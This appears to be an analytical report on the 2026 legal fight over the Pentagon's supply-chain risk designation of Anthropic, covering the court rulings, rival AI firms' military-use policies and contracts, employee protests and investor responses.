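Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it worried in 2010 that a globalized technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert the system. To reduce this risk, the defense secretary may exclude a supplier from those systems and from the technology that contractors supply for them.

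Before excluding a company, he must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered. The Pentagon's own rules require a risk assessment by the undersecretary for intelligence. An excluded company can sue in an ordinary federal trial court, which is how the case reached Lin.

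The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives a similar power to the heads of other agencies too. Its definition is wider because it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. An agency must normally notify the supplier and let it respond before excluding it, but the agency can act first if there is an urgent national security interest, and Hegseth used this exception.

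A company can challenge such an exclusion by petitioning the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Both courts had little precedent to guide them. Lawfare, a legal publication, found only one earlier publicly reported use of either law, in September 2025.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 2018 act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
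|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What Hegseth's designation covered | Purchases for national security systems, including through contractors | Pentagon purchases, including through subcontractors |
| Notice before exclusion | The statute does not require it | Required unless the need is urgent |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
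| Result | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful, 2–1 (September 25) |

Neither law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute did. They argued that the court should ignore what he wrote because he could not have meant it, but they would not agree to an order against enforcing the ban. Meanwhile, law firms had told clients that military contractors might be wise to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic.

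### The harm claimed and the harm shown

The deals Anthropic listed in its March court filings were worth far less than the billions of dollars it said it could lose. In the judgment, Lin also cited a partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract that replaced Claude with a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. That agency does not work on weapons, so the loss is a fair example of retaliation reaching beyond the disputed deal.

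The government replied that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had kept rising. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the measures in March. She was right that this growth cannot show what a lasting government-wide ban would have cost the company.

The narrower penalty, exclusion under the 2018 act, stayed in force throughout the spring because the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it. Anthropic's run-rate revenue still more than tripled between February and May, so a developer growing this fast could evidently survive exclusion from Pentagon work. It is unknown whether it could have survived the wider ban as comfortably, because that ban was in force for only about five weeks.

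Trade associations for government contractors described a different kind of harm, telling Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. In another brief, 38 people who work at major AI companies warned that the penalties would chill professional debate about the technology's risks. Both groups supported Anthropic and had reason to emphasize the danger. But the effect they described is the one that matters most for other developers' safety lines, and a later court victory for Anthropic would not fully undo it.

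### Lin's rulings

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* (Beck, 2026) summarizes the five claims in the San Francisco complaint as unlawful procedure, unconstitutional retaliation and denial of a fair process. On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction to block Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the § 3252 designation while the case went on.

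She wrote that the Pentagon could simply have stopped using Claude if it was worried about its chain of command, and that the measures looked like "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, so the injunction remained in force.

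Lin's final judgment on August 27 reached the same conclusion. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the penalties would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for the penalties. The government could still win by proving that it would have imposed them even without the speech.

Officials themselves supplied much of the evidence of motive. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memo that the rising risk was due partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also thought that announcing the punishment on social media, before anyone had done the required paperwork, made sense mainly as a way to make an example of the company.

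The government said it had punished Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years without penalty, and the penalties came only when it rejected the term. The ultimatum of February 24 supports this account, since Hegseth made the designation depend on whether Anthropic would accept all lawful uses and did not ask Amodei to stop giving interviews.

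Lin answered that the bans had been in the contract for two years, and that nobody at the Pentagon had called them a security risk until the disagreement was in the newspapers. The government had also told her that accepting the term would not have removed the danger, which made it hard to argue that rejecting it was the whole cause of the danger.

Neither answer entirely separates Anthropic's speech from its refusal. The Pentagon tolerated the bans before it adopted its all-lawful-uses policy, so that tolerance is weak evidence of how it would have treated a silent refusal afterwards. The breadth of the penalties is better evidence for Lin's conclusion, because a department that wanted only an unrestricted model had no need to stop the housing finance regulator from using Claude.

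The Constitution protects criticism of the government, but it does not oblige the government to accept a seller's terms. This distinction matters a great deal in court, but it may hardly matter to a developer deciding whether to hold a safety line, because the developer will fear punishment both for criticizing the government and for insisting on its own terms.

The government normally has more freedom to react to the speech of its employees and contractors than to other citizens' speech. Courts weigh the speaker's rights against the government's needs as an employer or buyer. Lin held that this test did not apply, because forbidding private companies to trade with each other goes beyond a buyer's role. She added that Anthropic would have won under the test anyway. At the July hearing, she had asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop a company from criticizing the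 president, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process. Anthropic did not see the reasons for its designation until the lawsuit. An earlier exchange could have corrected the mistaken belief that the company could control deployed models. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labeled a Chinese military company. That court had required the government to give notice and hear the company's side first, unless the government could show a particular need for urgency.

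She read "adversary" and "sabotage" in the statute to mean covert attacks, which are nearly the opposite of a supplier openly stating its restrictions and arguing for them. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He gave Congress no discussion of less intrusive measures. The rules called for the undersecretary for intelligence to provide the risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

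Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had clearly exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. As in March, she left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and choose another supplier. Her judgment protected the company from a campaign against its other business, but gave it no right to remain a military supplier on its own terms.

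### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On April 8, three judges in the Washington case refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They agreed to hear the case quickly and called its questions "novel and difficult", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Those questions include what counts as a supply-chain risk and what was urgent enough to justify the shortened procedure.

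At the hearing on May 19, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao seemed more worried about the model than about Anthropic's motives. Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought Hegseth had overreached.

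The same three judges upheld the exclusion two to one on September 25. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), Katsas found in his majority opinion that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk of the kind the 2018 act covers. The restrictions Anthropic builds into its models had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The parties had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas.

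Defense News reported that Katsas took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing an operation to fail. He acknowledged risks on both sides, but held that the president and the defense secretary must decide how to balance them.

He also rejected the constitutional claims. In his view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supports more AI regulation. He thought Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion, although that chance came after the exclusion took effect.

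Henderson disagreed about what the law covers. In her view, a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" does not give the government grounds to blacklist it, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading is close to Lin's reading of the older law, even though the 2018 act does not require the person creating the risk to be an adversary.

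Her reading seems more natural. In both laws the general phrase comes after sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests Congress had hidden interference in mind. If an openly stated limit counts as manipulation, then so might a software license that caps the number of users. The majority's reading also has a practical argument for it, because advance warning doesn't help a commander whose software stops working.

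Katsas and Lin gave different accounts of Anthropic as a supplier. The refusals Lin discusses occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude. Anthropic worked to fix the problem, and the agency made no recorded complaint about the result. Lin describes the limits on military use as purely contractual, while Katsas considered the restrictions part of the product and a reason to doubt it.

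Some of this difference comes from how much each judge deferred to the defense secretary. Lin wanted evidence that Anthropic might sabotage something. Katsas asked whether the Pentagon could reasonably worry that Claude would not perform, which is a much easier test to meet.

The two rulings can still both stand because they concern different penalties. Katsas reviewed an exclusion from one department's purchases, while Lin also reviewed a government-wide ban and an order to private companies. The judges also considered somewhat different speech, with Katsas looking at Anthropic's support for regulation and Lin mainly at its public criticism of the Pentagon during the dispute. The rulings conflict most over the designation itself, which Hegseth made under both laws on the same day and for much the same reasons.

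On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress had described the threats it had in mind, though he accepts that such evidence of purpose does not settle a case by itself. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favored the executive. Three cases are too few to predict from with much confidence, but they show that the request is more than a formality. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20.

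### How much the law protects a company that refuses

A developer can refuse the Pentagon's terms and lose the contract, and no court has suggested that the Pentagon must keep buying from it. It is unclear whether the government could instead compel the developer to supply a model without its limits. Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, so no judge has ruled on whether it gives the government that power. Developers therefore cannot be sure that they could refuse as a last resort.

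Legal protection against the widest penalties is fairly good. The government has admitted that no statute supports a ban on contractors' private dealings, and Lin's order against that ban and the government-wide one was still in force when the D.C. Circuit ruled. But her first injunction came 27 days after the penalties and took effect a week after that, and it did not bring back customers who had already left. A smaller company might not have survived that long or been able to pay for two lawsuits at once.

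It also depended on unusually revealing evidence. Officials announced their motives on social media, had the man negotiating the contract assess the risk, and kept bargaining with the company after declaring it a threat. Future officials could instead cite nothing but the disputed term and the model's reliability, follow every procedural step, and limit the exclusion to their own department. The D.C. Circuit's ruling suggests they would probably win, even if they privately wanted to punish the company for its views.

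The law currently offers developers very little protection against exclusion from military work. The share of lost revenue that a company can expect to recover in court (r in the earlier model) therefore depends on the customer. It may be high for sales to ordinary businesses and civilian agencies, which remain free to buy from Anthropic, but it is close to zero for work on Pentagon contracts. A developer with few military customers can treat the September ruling as a nuisance, but one that has built its business around defense has much more reason to give in on a safety limit, or to avoid setting one at all.

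If the full court adopted Henderson's reading on rehearing, an open refusal would no longer count as a supply-chain risk under the 2018 act. The Pentagon's main lawful response to a supplier whose terms it disliked would then be to buy from another supplier.

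## Military and surveillance limits at OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

Three of Anthropic's largest rivals dropped published limits on military work before Hegseth issued his ultimatum: OpenAI in January 2024, Meta in November 2024 and Google in February 2025. There is no public sign that officials had threatened any of them over those limits, so their decisions help show what developers do without government pressure.

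### The wording the companies dropped

Google's limits grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone footage. Google's part was identifying and classifying objects in the images with machine learning, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). In April 2018 thousands of employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the next month, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). Google decided not to renew the contract.

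Days later, on June 7, Google published AI principles listing four kinds of technology it would not design or deploy. It ruled out weapons and other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", technology that breached human rights or international law, and technology likely to do more harm than good. Google said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue. It described the principles as "concrete standards" that would affect its business decisions.

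On February 4, 2025, Google replaced the list, including its flat bans on weapons and surveillance, with three broad tenets. In the post introducing them, *Responsible AI*, Google still promised to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to weigh benefits against risks. Google said it made the change because AI had become a general-purpose technology, governments and standards bodies now published common principles, and democracies should lead in a global competition and work with companies to support national security.

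Google announced in a post that it was updating its principles, but did not mention the bans it had removed. When the news agency AFP asked about them, a spokesperson pointed to the same post, according to Fortune (2025). Senator Markey's office published a letter to Google that also complained about the post's "vague language".

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new policy still barred customers from harming people or seeking to "develop or use weapons", but it dropped the general ban on military use. OpenAI did not announce the change, which The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed two days later.

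OpenAI had said it rewrote the page to make it "clearer" and "more readable". When The Intercept asked about the missing words, a spokesperson added that the company wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OpenAI told Verdict that it had been unclear whether the old wording allowed such projects. That would be a good reason to add an exception for defensive software, but it does not explain why OpenAI deleted the whole category.

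Meta's usage policy for Llama, its family of freely downloadable models, banned military, warfare and espionage uses. On November 4, 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in a company post that Meta was making an exception for US defense and national security agencies and for contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. The policy's wording stayed the same, and the ban still applied to everyone else. Clegg argued that America and its allies would benefit if American open models, rather than Chinese ones, became the world's standard.

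xAI does not belong in this comparison, because it does not seem to have published a ban on military use that it could drop.

### Money, conviction or fear

Fear of the government is a poor explanation for OpenAI's change. The Biden administration, still in office, was not pushing reluctant companies to supply chatbots to the army. In November 2023 the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, had warned that most commercial AI products were not yet "technically mature enough" to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles. Given those doubts, a company had little reason to fear refusing to supply the Pentagon.

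However, the Pentagon was clearly interested, and OpenAI named a project it was already working on. Eighteen months later, the Pentagon chose OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI for AI work under agreements worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Market opportunity is the explanation that best fits this sequence.

It fits Meta less well, because Meta gave Llama away. Three days before Clegg announced that the US military could use Llama, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an older Llama model for their own use, a risk American critics of open models had long warned about. Letting the US military use Llama was an easy way to show that open models also served the country, and perhaps to discourage officials from restricting them. That would be anticipatory compliance of a sort,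 although the threat to Meta was regulation of its releases rather than punishment for refusing the army. Clegg's post appeared the day before the presidential election, so Trump's victory cannot have caused it.

Google's policy change is the one most plausibly explained by fear of the Trump administration, though the new administration may have affected the timing more than the decision. Google dropped its bans two weeks after Trump's inauguration, which Pichai attended, and while the Justice Department was asking a court to break up parts of its business. But it had been moving back toward the Pentagon for years, and Markey's letter cites a 2021 Wired article on the subject. OpenAI and Meta had also loosened their limits under the previous president, which suggests that a company in Google's position could do the same without fearing Trump. By February 2025, two competitors had already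 made the change and officials in Washington would welcome it, so a company that already wanted to drop its pledge could do so with little risk.

A sincere change of view about national security is harder to rule out. All three companies gave some version of it as a reason, and many people outside the industry came to similar conclusions after Russia invaded Ukraine and China's AI improved. The change was also profitable. But a company that has changed its mind on principle should be willing to say which promise it no longer believes in and why. Meta did so, but OpenAI and Google did not mention the words they deleted, which suggests that they expected staff or customers to object.

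### What the rivals signed in 2026

xAI was the first to accept the all-lawful-uses clause for classified work. It had signed by February 23, the day before Hegseth met Amodei, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Until then Claude had been the only such model on the military's classified systems. The Pentagon was also speeding up its talks with Google and OpenAI, but a source told Axios that OpenAI was "not close to getting a deal".

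OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon on February 27, hours after Anthropic's refusal, as AFP's *OpenAI says to 'amend' Pentagon deal to ensure surveillance safeguards* (2026) reported. The next day it published extracts from the contract and a defense of it in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). OpenAI listed three red lines. Two were the same as Anthropic's and ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. The third banned high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system. Yet the contract let the Pentagon use the model "for all lawful purposes", a term Anthropic had refused.

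OpenAI said it wanted to calm the dispute as well as supply the military. It asked the government to offer the same terms to every developer and told officials not to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Some customers still boycotted ChatGPT, and Altman apologized for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", according to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. On March 2, OpenAI published two additional sentences on surveillance that the Pentagon had accepted.

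Google signed its deal two months later, on April 27, and described it as an amendment to its existing contract, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Google has not published the terms. The Information, a technology news site, reported that they allow "any lawful government purpose", and Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* adds that they give Google no "right to control or veto" what the government does. Google said it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

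On May 1, the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* listed eight suppliers for its classified networks, all for "lawful operational use". They were SpaceX (which had bought xAI in February), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the startup Reflection. Meta was not on the list.

| | Basic permission | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Control of safeguards |
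|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Uses its policy allowed | Mass surveillance banned | Lethal autonomous warfare banned | Anthropic could not monitor or alter deployed models |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Deliberate surveillance banned, even with purchased data | Banned where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI, by its own account |
| Google, as reported | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance | "Should not" be used without appropriate human oversight | Google must adjust filters at the government's request |
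| xAI | All lawful uses | No limit made public | No limit made public | Not public |

Political risk is a more plausible cause here than in the earlier changes. By April, Google had seen the Pentagon punish a supplier for refusing the same clause. Nolan notes that Google could argue refusing would bring "significant legal and business risks". In his essay *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, a safety researcher who opposed the deal, recalls senior managers insisting that Google would not cave. If he remembers correctly, those managers saw signing as giving in to pressure. But Google had also dropped its weapons pledge 14 months earlier and already supplied the Pentagon's unclassified systems. It may have wanted the work anyway, with the threat removing any remaining hesitation.

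xAI's decision needs less explanation. It accepted the clause before anybody had been punished and apparently had no published limit to defend.

### Which limits bind

A contract term that repeats existing law forbids only what is already illegal, though it also lets the supplier cancel the contract after a breach. The government can loosen that limit by changing the law or interpreting it more permissively. A term that forbids something legal restricts the government further, provided the supplier can detect a breach and act on it.

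Anthropic's two bans went further than the law, but the company had no direct way to check whether the military was obeying them. Most of the published terms in OpenAI's contract stay close to existing law, but OpenAI claims to have much better means of enforcing them.

The Pentagon may not use the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause forbids nothing where none of these requires such control. The contract also cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, for its rules on testing. That directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is looser than requiring a person to approve each strike, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. The term on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only those that already need human approval under law, regulation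 or Department policy, so it would not stop a computer from running a social credit system if a future law allowed it.

OpenAI's first wording on surveillance was also weak. It banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", to the extent consistent with a list of laws. A program with a few constraints might be allowed, and a government lawyer could argue that records on sale from a data broker are not private. Legal experts told Nolan that the law lets agencies buy and analyze such records, as Amodei had argued.

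The sentences added in March largely close this gap. They bar the Pentagon from deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with "commercially acquired" personal information. This goes beyond existing law and is the strongest limit in the published text. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still allow a search aimed at foreigners that also collects information on Americans. The passage also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", so the government might read it as banning only what is already illegal, although the sentence about purchased data would then have no purpose.

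It is odd that the Pentagon accepted those sentences while it was punishing Anthropic over closely related ones. The Pentagon may have objected less to the limit than to a supplier telling it what it could do, or it may have wanted to help a cooperative company through a difficult week. Either way, the dispute with Anthropic was probably about more than how the government meant to use the model.

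OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services without a new agreement. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that the company had not released the full contract, so outsiders could not tell whether it included this promise. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, told one critic that she had no obligation to share contract language. She added that she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place".

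OpenAI also says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons law as it stands today, so later changes could not loosen the limits. The published extracts only partly support this. The only document they date is the weapons directive, which they cite in connection with testing. The phrase that triggers the weapons ban, "law, regulation, or Department policy", has no date. Unless an unpublished clause sets one, a court could easily read the phrase as including later changes.

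OpenAI's best argument is that its technical controls make its red lines "more enforceable." It runs the model in its own cloud setup, with a "safety stack" of filters that it controls and updates, and its security-cleared staff work alongside the users, so it can see and block some misuse directly. OpenAI also says that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract doesn't provide. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that today's large models are too big and slow to run on a drone. But a model in a data center could still select targets and send them to a weapon over a radio link, so keeping the model in the cloud doesn't rule out every design for an autonomous weapon.

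Outsiders can check little of this. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 27 agreement. The agreement also provides for OpenAI engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, to help the military use the model. They might notice misuse, but they will also be under some pressure to make things work. Biddle found no oversight section in the papers released for Google and xAI, but this is weak evidence about those companies because the government had not yet handed over their classified agreements.

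One version of OpenAI's contract described models built for national security with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely turn down a request. OpenAI says this was a Pentagon draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the signed agreement omits it. The government's lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version but withdrew the confirmation within hours, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The corresponding passage in the February 27 agreement is blacked out.

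Most likely, the Pentagon asked for the phrase and OpenAI got it removed. If so, OpenAI held a line that drew very little public attention, which suggests it acted more from conviction than from concern for its reputation. But milder wording with a similar effect may have replaced the phrase.

The published terms do not settle what happens if OpenAI's filters block a lawful use. The Pentagon may use the models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI claims "full discretion" over the filters. In September the D.C. Circuit accepted a model's refusals as part of the case for excluding Anthropic, so a supplier that used its filters to block a lawful military request would be taking a known risk. Cancelling the contract, OpenAI's remedy for a breach, carries the same risk. Even if its limits are legally enforceable, OpenAI may not enforce them for fear of the consequences.

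Google's terms are weaker on almost every point. According to Nolan, the contract names two purposes that Google's technology is not meant to serve and "should not" serve: mass surveillance inside the United States, and autonomous weapons without suitable human oversight. Experts told her that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said that Google has to remove its filters if they stop the government from doing something lawful. He saw some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance in OpenAI's contract and none in Google's. But he warned that OpenAI had published less of its text, and that other clauses might undo the guarantee.

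The Pentagon's arguments about democratic control and reliability also support terms like Google's. Even Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer and a critic of military AI, told The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to make wartime decisions that should belong to states. She objected both to companies' targeting recommendations and to their power over the guardrails. But Google went further than these arguments require, because it could have left every decision to the government and still asked for a binding promise not to do two things that the Pentagon says it does not want to do.

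OpenAI's surveillance limit probably restricts the Pentagon to some extent. Its weapons limit adds little to the Pentagon's own rules and depends mostly on where the model runs.

### Staff letters, briefs and resignations

Staff protests worked in 2018, when Google gave up Maven and wrote its pledge within about two months of the petition. They achieved much less in 2026, when Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military. More than 560 employees had signed a letter against the new Pentagon deal when news of the deal broke, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. A week later, a DeepMind researcher put the total at around a thousand. Thousands had signed the 2018 petition, when Google had about half as many employees.

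Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, gave Fortune two explanations. She said that layoffs have made technology workers easier to replace, and that Google learned from Maven to shut down the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that employees had used to organize. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal because management had never clearly told them that it was negotiating or had signed one. In terms of the earlier model, Google lowered the chance of discovery even among its own staff.

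Employees resigned anyway. A Google director left in June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). Turner's departure became public in July. Two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left in October. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* reports that Liguori had been on leave since Google signed, and cites a BBC report that others had left or were preparing to. Kirsch said that Google's oversight of military uses was not meaningful. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles and gives employees ways to raise concerns.

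Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of robotics, resigned in early March. She wrote that surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation than the company gave them. Her complaint was partly about speed, and it is hard to dismiss because OpenAI had to amend the contract within three days of defending it.

Some employees of rival companies also backed Anthropic in court. Turner reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed a supporting brief, separate from the one by 38 AI workers. About a month and a half later, Google accepted the clause that Anthropic had refused, so Dean's personal support evidently did not commit his employer.

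OpenAI adopted a stronger limit on surveillance in response to complaints from its staff, its customers and the press. Because all three complained during the same few days, nobody can say how much the staff contributed. Google faced a similar protest from its employees with far less public attention, and there is no sign that it changed anything in response. This suggests that employees are most effective when customers are angry too. It may also matter that OpenAI depends heavily on a consumer chatbot that people can easily stop using.

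### What a refusal prevents when a rival signs

xAI had already supplied the Pentagon with a model for all lawful uses, so the Pentagon still had one after Anthropic refused. The chance that a rival would supply the service anyway, q, may have been uncertain in January, but it was close to 1 by the evening of February 27.

Even after a rival signs a contract, replacing a product can take months. Defense officials admitted to Axios that removing Claude would be very difficult. According to Biddle, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that the military had used Claude in its bombardment of Iran, including to identify targets, even after Hegseth's ban. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined the GenAI.mil portal only at the end of August. A refusal by the leading supplier can therefore delay the customer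 by some months or force it to use a worse model for a while. This matters very little unless the delay gives Congress time to act.

The portal also shows how quickly the delay can end. Google's Gemini alone raised the portal's daily users from 80,000 at its launch in December to 1.5 million by June, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026).

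The companies that could replace Claude also differ between Anthropic's two limits. Any good language model can combine purchased records into a profile of someone's life, so several companies could replace Claude for surveillance. For autonomous weapons, the competitors may not be chatbot companies. Biddle cites an August New York Times report on fully autonomous drones that run machine-learning software on Nvidia chips, and Claude's absence would hardly hold back such weapons.

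Anthropic's refusal most clearly affected the terms its rivals accepted. OpenAI wrote its red lines into a contract, published part of it and then strengthened it while the public was comparing the two companies. OpenAI would probably have asked for less if Anthropic had quietly signed in January. If OpenAI's limit on purchased data holds, Anthropic helped protect Americans from a use of AI that it could not have prevented by withholding its own model. The simple form of the earlier model leaves out this effect because in it a substitute provides exactly what the first company refused to.

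But the effect seems to have faded within two months. Google signed weaker terms in April, when fewer people were watching, and by May the Pentagon had eight suppliers for its classified networks. The next developer to refuse will probably prevent very little, unless its model is much better than its competitors' or its refusal again attracts enough attention to change the terms other developers accept.

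## Investors, valuations and the risk of government retaliation

Anthropic's investors had far more at stake in the Pentagon dispute than a $200 million contract. In the first week of March 2026, many of them were trying to end the dispute, though no major backer is known to have asked the company to give up its two bans.

### Investors in the first week of March

Seven people told Reuters about the lobbying. Amodei had discussed the dispute with Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Two venture capital firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, had been in touch with Anthropic's executives and were talking to other investors about possible solutions. Some investors were also contacting people they knew in the Trump administration. They mainly wanted to stop the government from banning Claude at every company that works for the Pentagon. In the earlier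 model, this means they were trying to reduce the chance of retaliation (p) and the revenue exposed to it (L), and were not much concerned with the contract itself.

Jassy was less supportive. When Anthropic came up in his meeting with Hegseth, he declined to take its side, according to two people briefed on the meeting who spoke to Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*. In June, Roytburg put Amazon's investment in Anthropic at about $8 billion, with up to $25 billion more committed. But Amazon also sells rival models, and its cloud business was one of the eight suppliers that the Pentagon approved for its classified networks in May. Officials can therefore also pressure a developer through a shareholder that has its own government contracts to protect.

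Other well-known backers said nothing in public, though not necessarily because they disagreed with Amodei. One told Albergotti that speaking up might make the administration angrier, and another said Anthropic had asked it to keep quiet.

The technology industry objected collectively. On March 4 the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Nvidia, Apple and OpenAI, wrote to the Pentagon that it was concerned about reports of a supply-chain risk designation "in response to a procurement dispute". The letter did not name Anthropic or defend its bans. A trade group's letter is a fairly safe way to protest because no single company has to sign it, but this one came a day after Hegseth made his formal determination, too late to prevent it.

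The six smaller investors whom Mathews interviewed spoke more freely, and they disagreed with one another. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap said he "did not agree" with Anthropic's position. J.D. Russell, who runs Alpha Funds, respected the two limits but thought America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints, and he disliked seeing the matter aired in public. Alberto Emprin, an Italian investor, published a defense of Amodei. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to be a "net positive" for the business, and said Amodei had done the right thing either way.

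Anthropic had roughly 270 investors besides the largest ones, and some of the six investors held their stakes only through special-purpose vehicles, which pool money to buy into a single company. The six investors' views show the range of opinion among shareholders, but Amodei had little reason to fear any of them. The investors who could have put real pressure on him stayed silent or talked to him privately.

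### Why surrender looked expensive

The investors who thought Amodei could no longer openly give in were worried about employees and customers. Many employees had joined a company whose founders left OpenAI over safety, and their skills were in demand elsewhere. Many customers were new, and Anthropic said more people signed up on Monday, March 2, than on any previous day.

By refusing, Anthropic had therefore made it more damaging to give in later. A quiet concession in January would have disappointed people who already worked at Anthropic or used Claude. In March it would also have disappointed those who had just come because of the refusal, and new chatbot users can easily leave. Investors had also just seen the backlash against OpenAI's deal.

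This reasoning applies to open surrender. A compromise worded so that both sides could claim success would have done the company much less harm, and most of the backers seem to have wanted one. Amodei told investors on March 3 that the company would keep looking for a solution with the Pentagon. A person could want to calm the dispute and still want to keep the bans.

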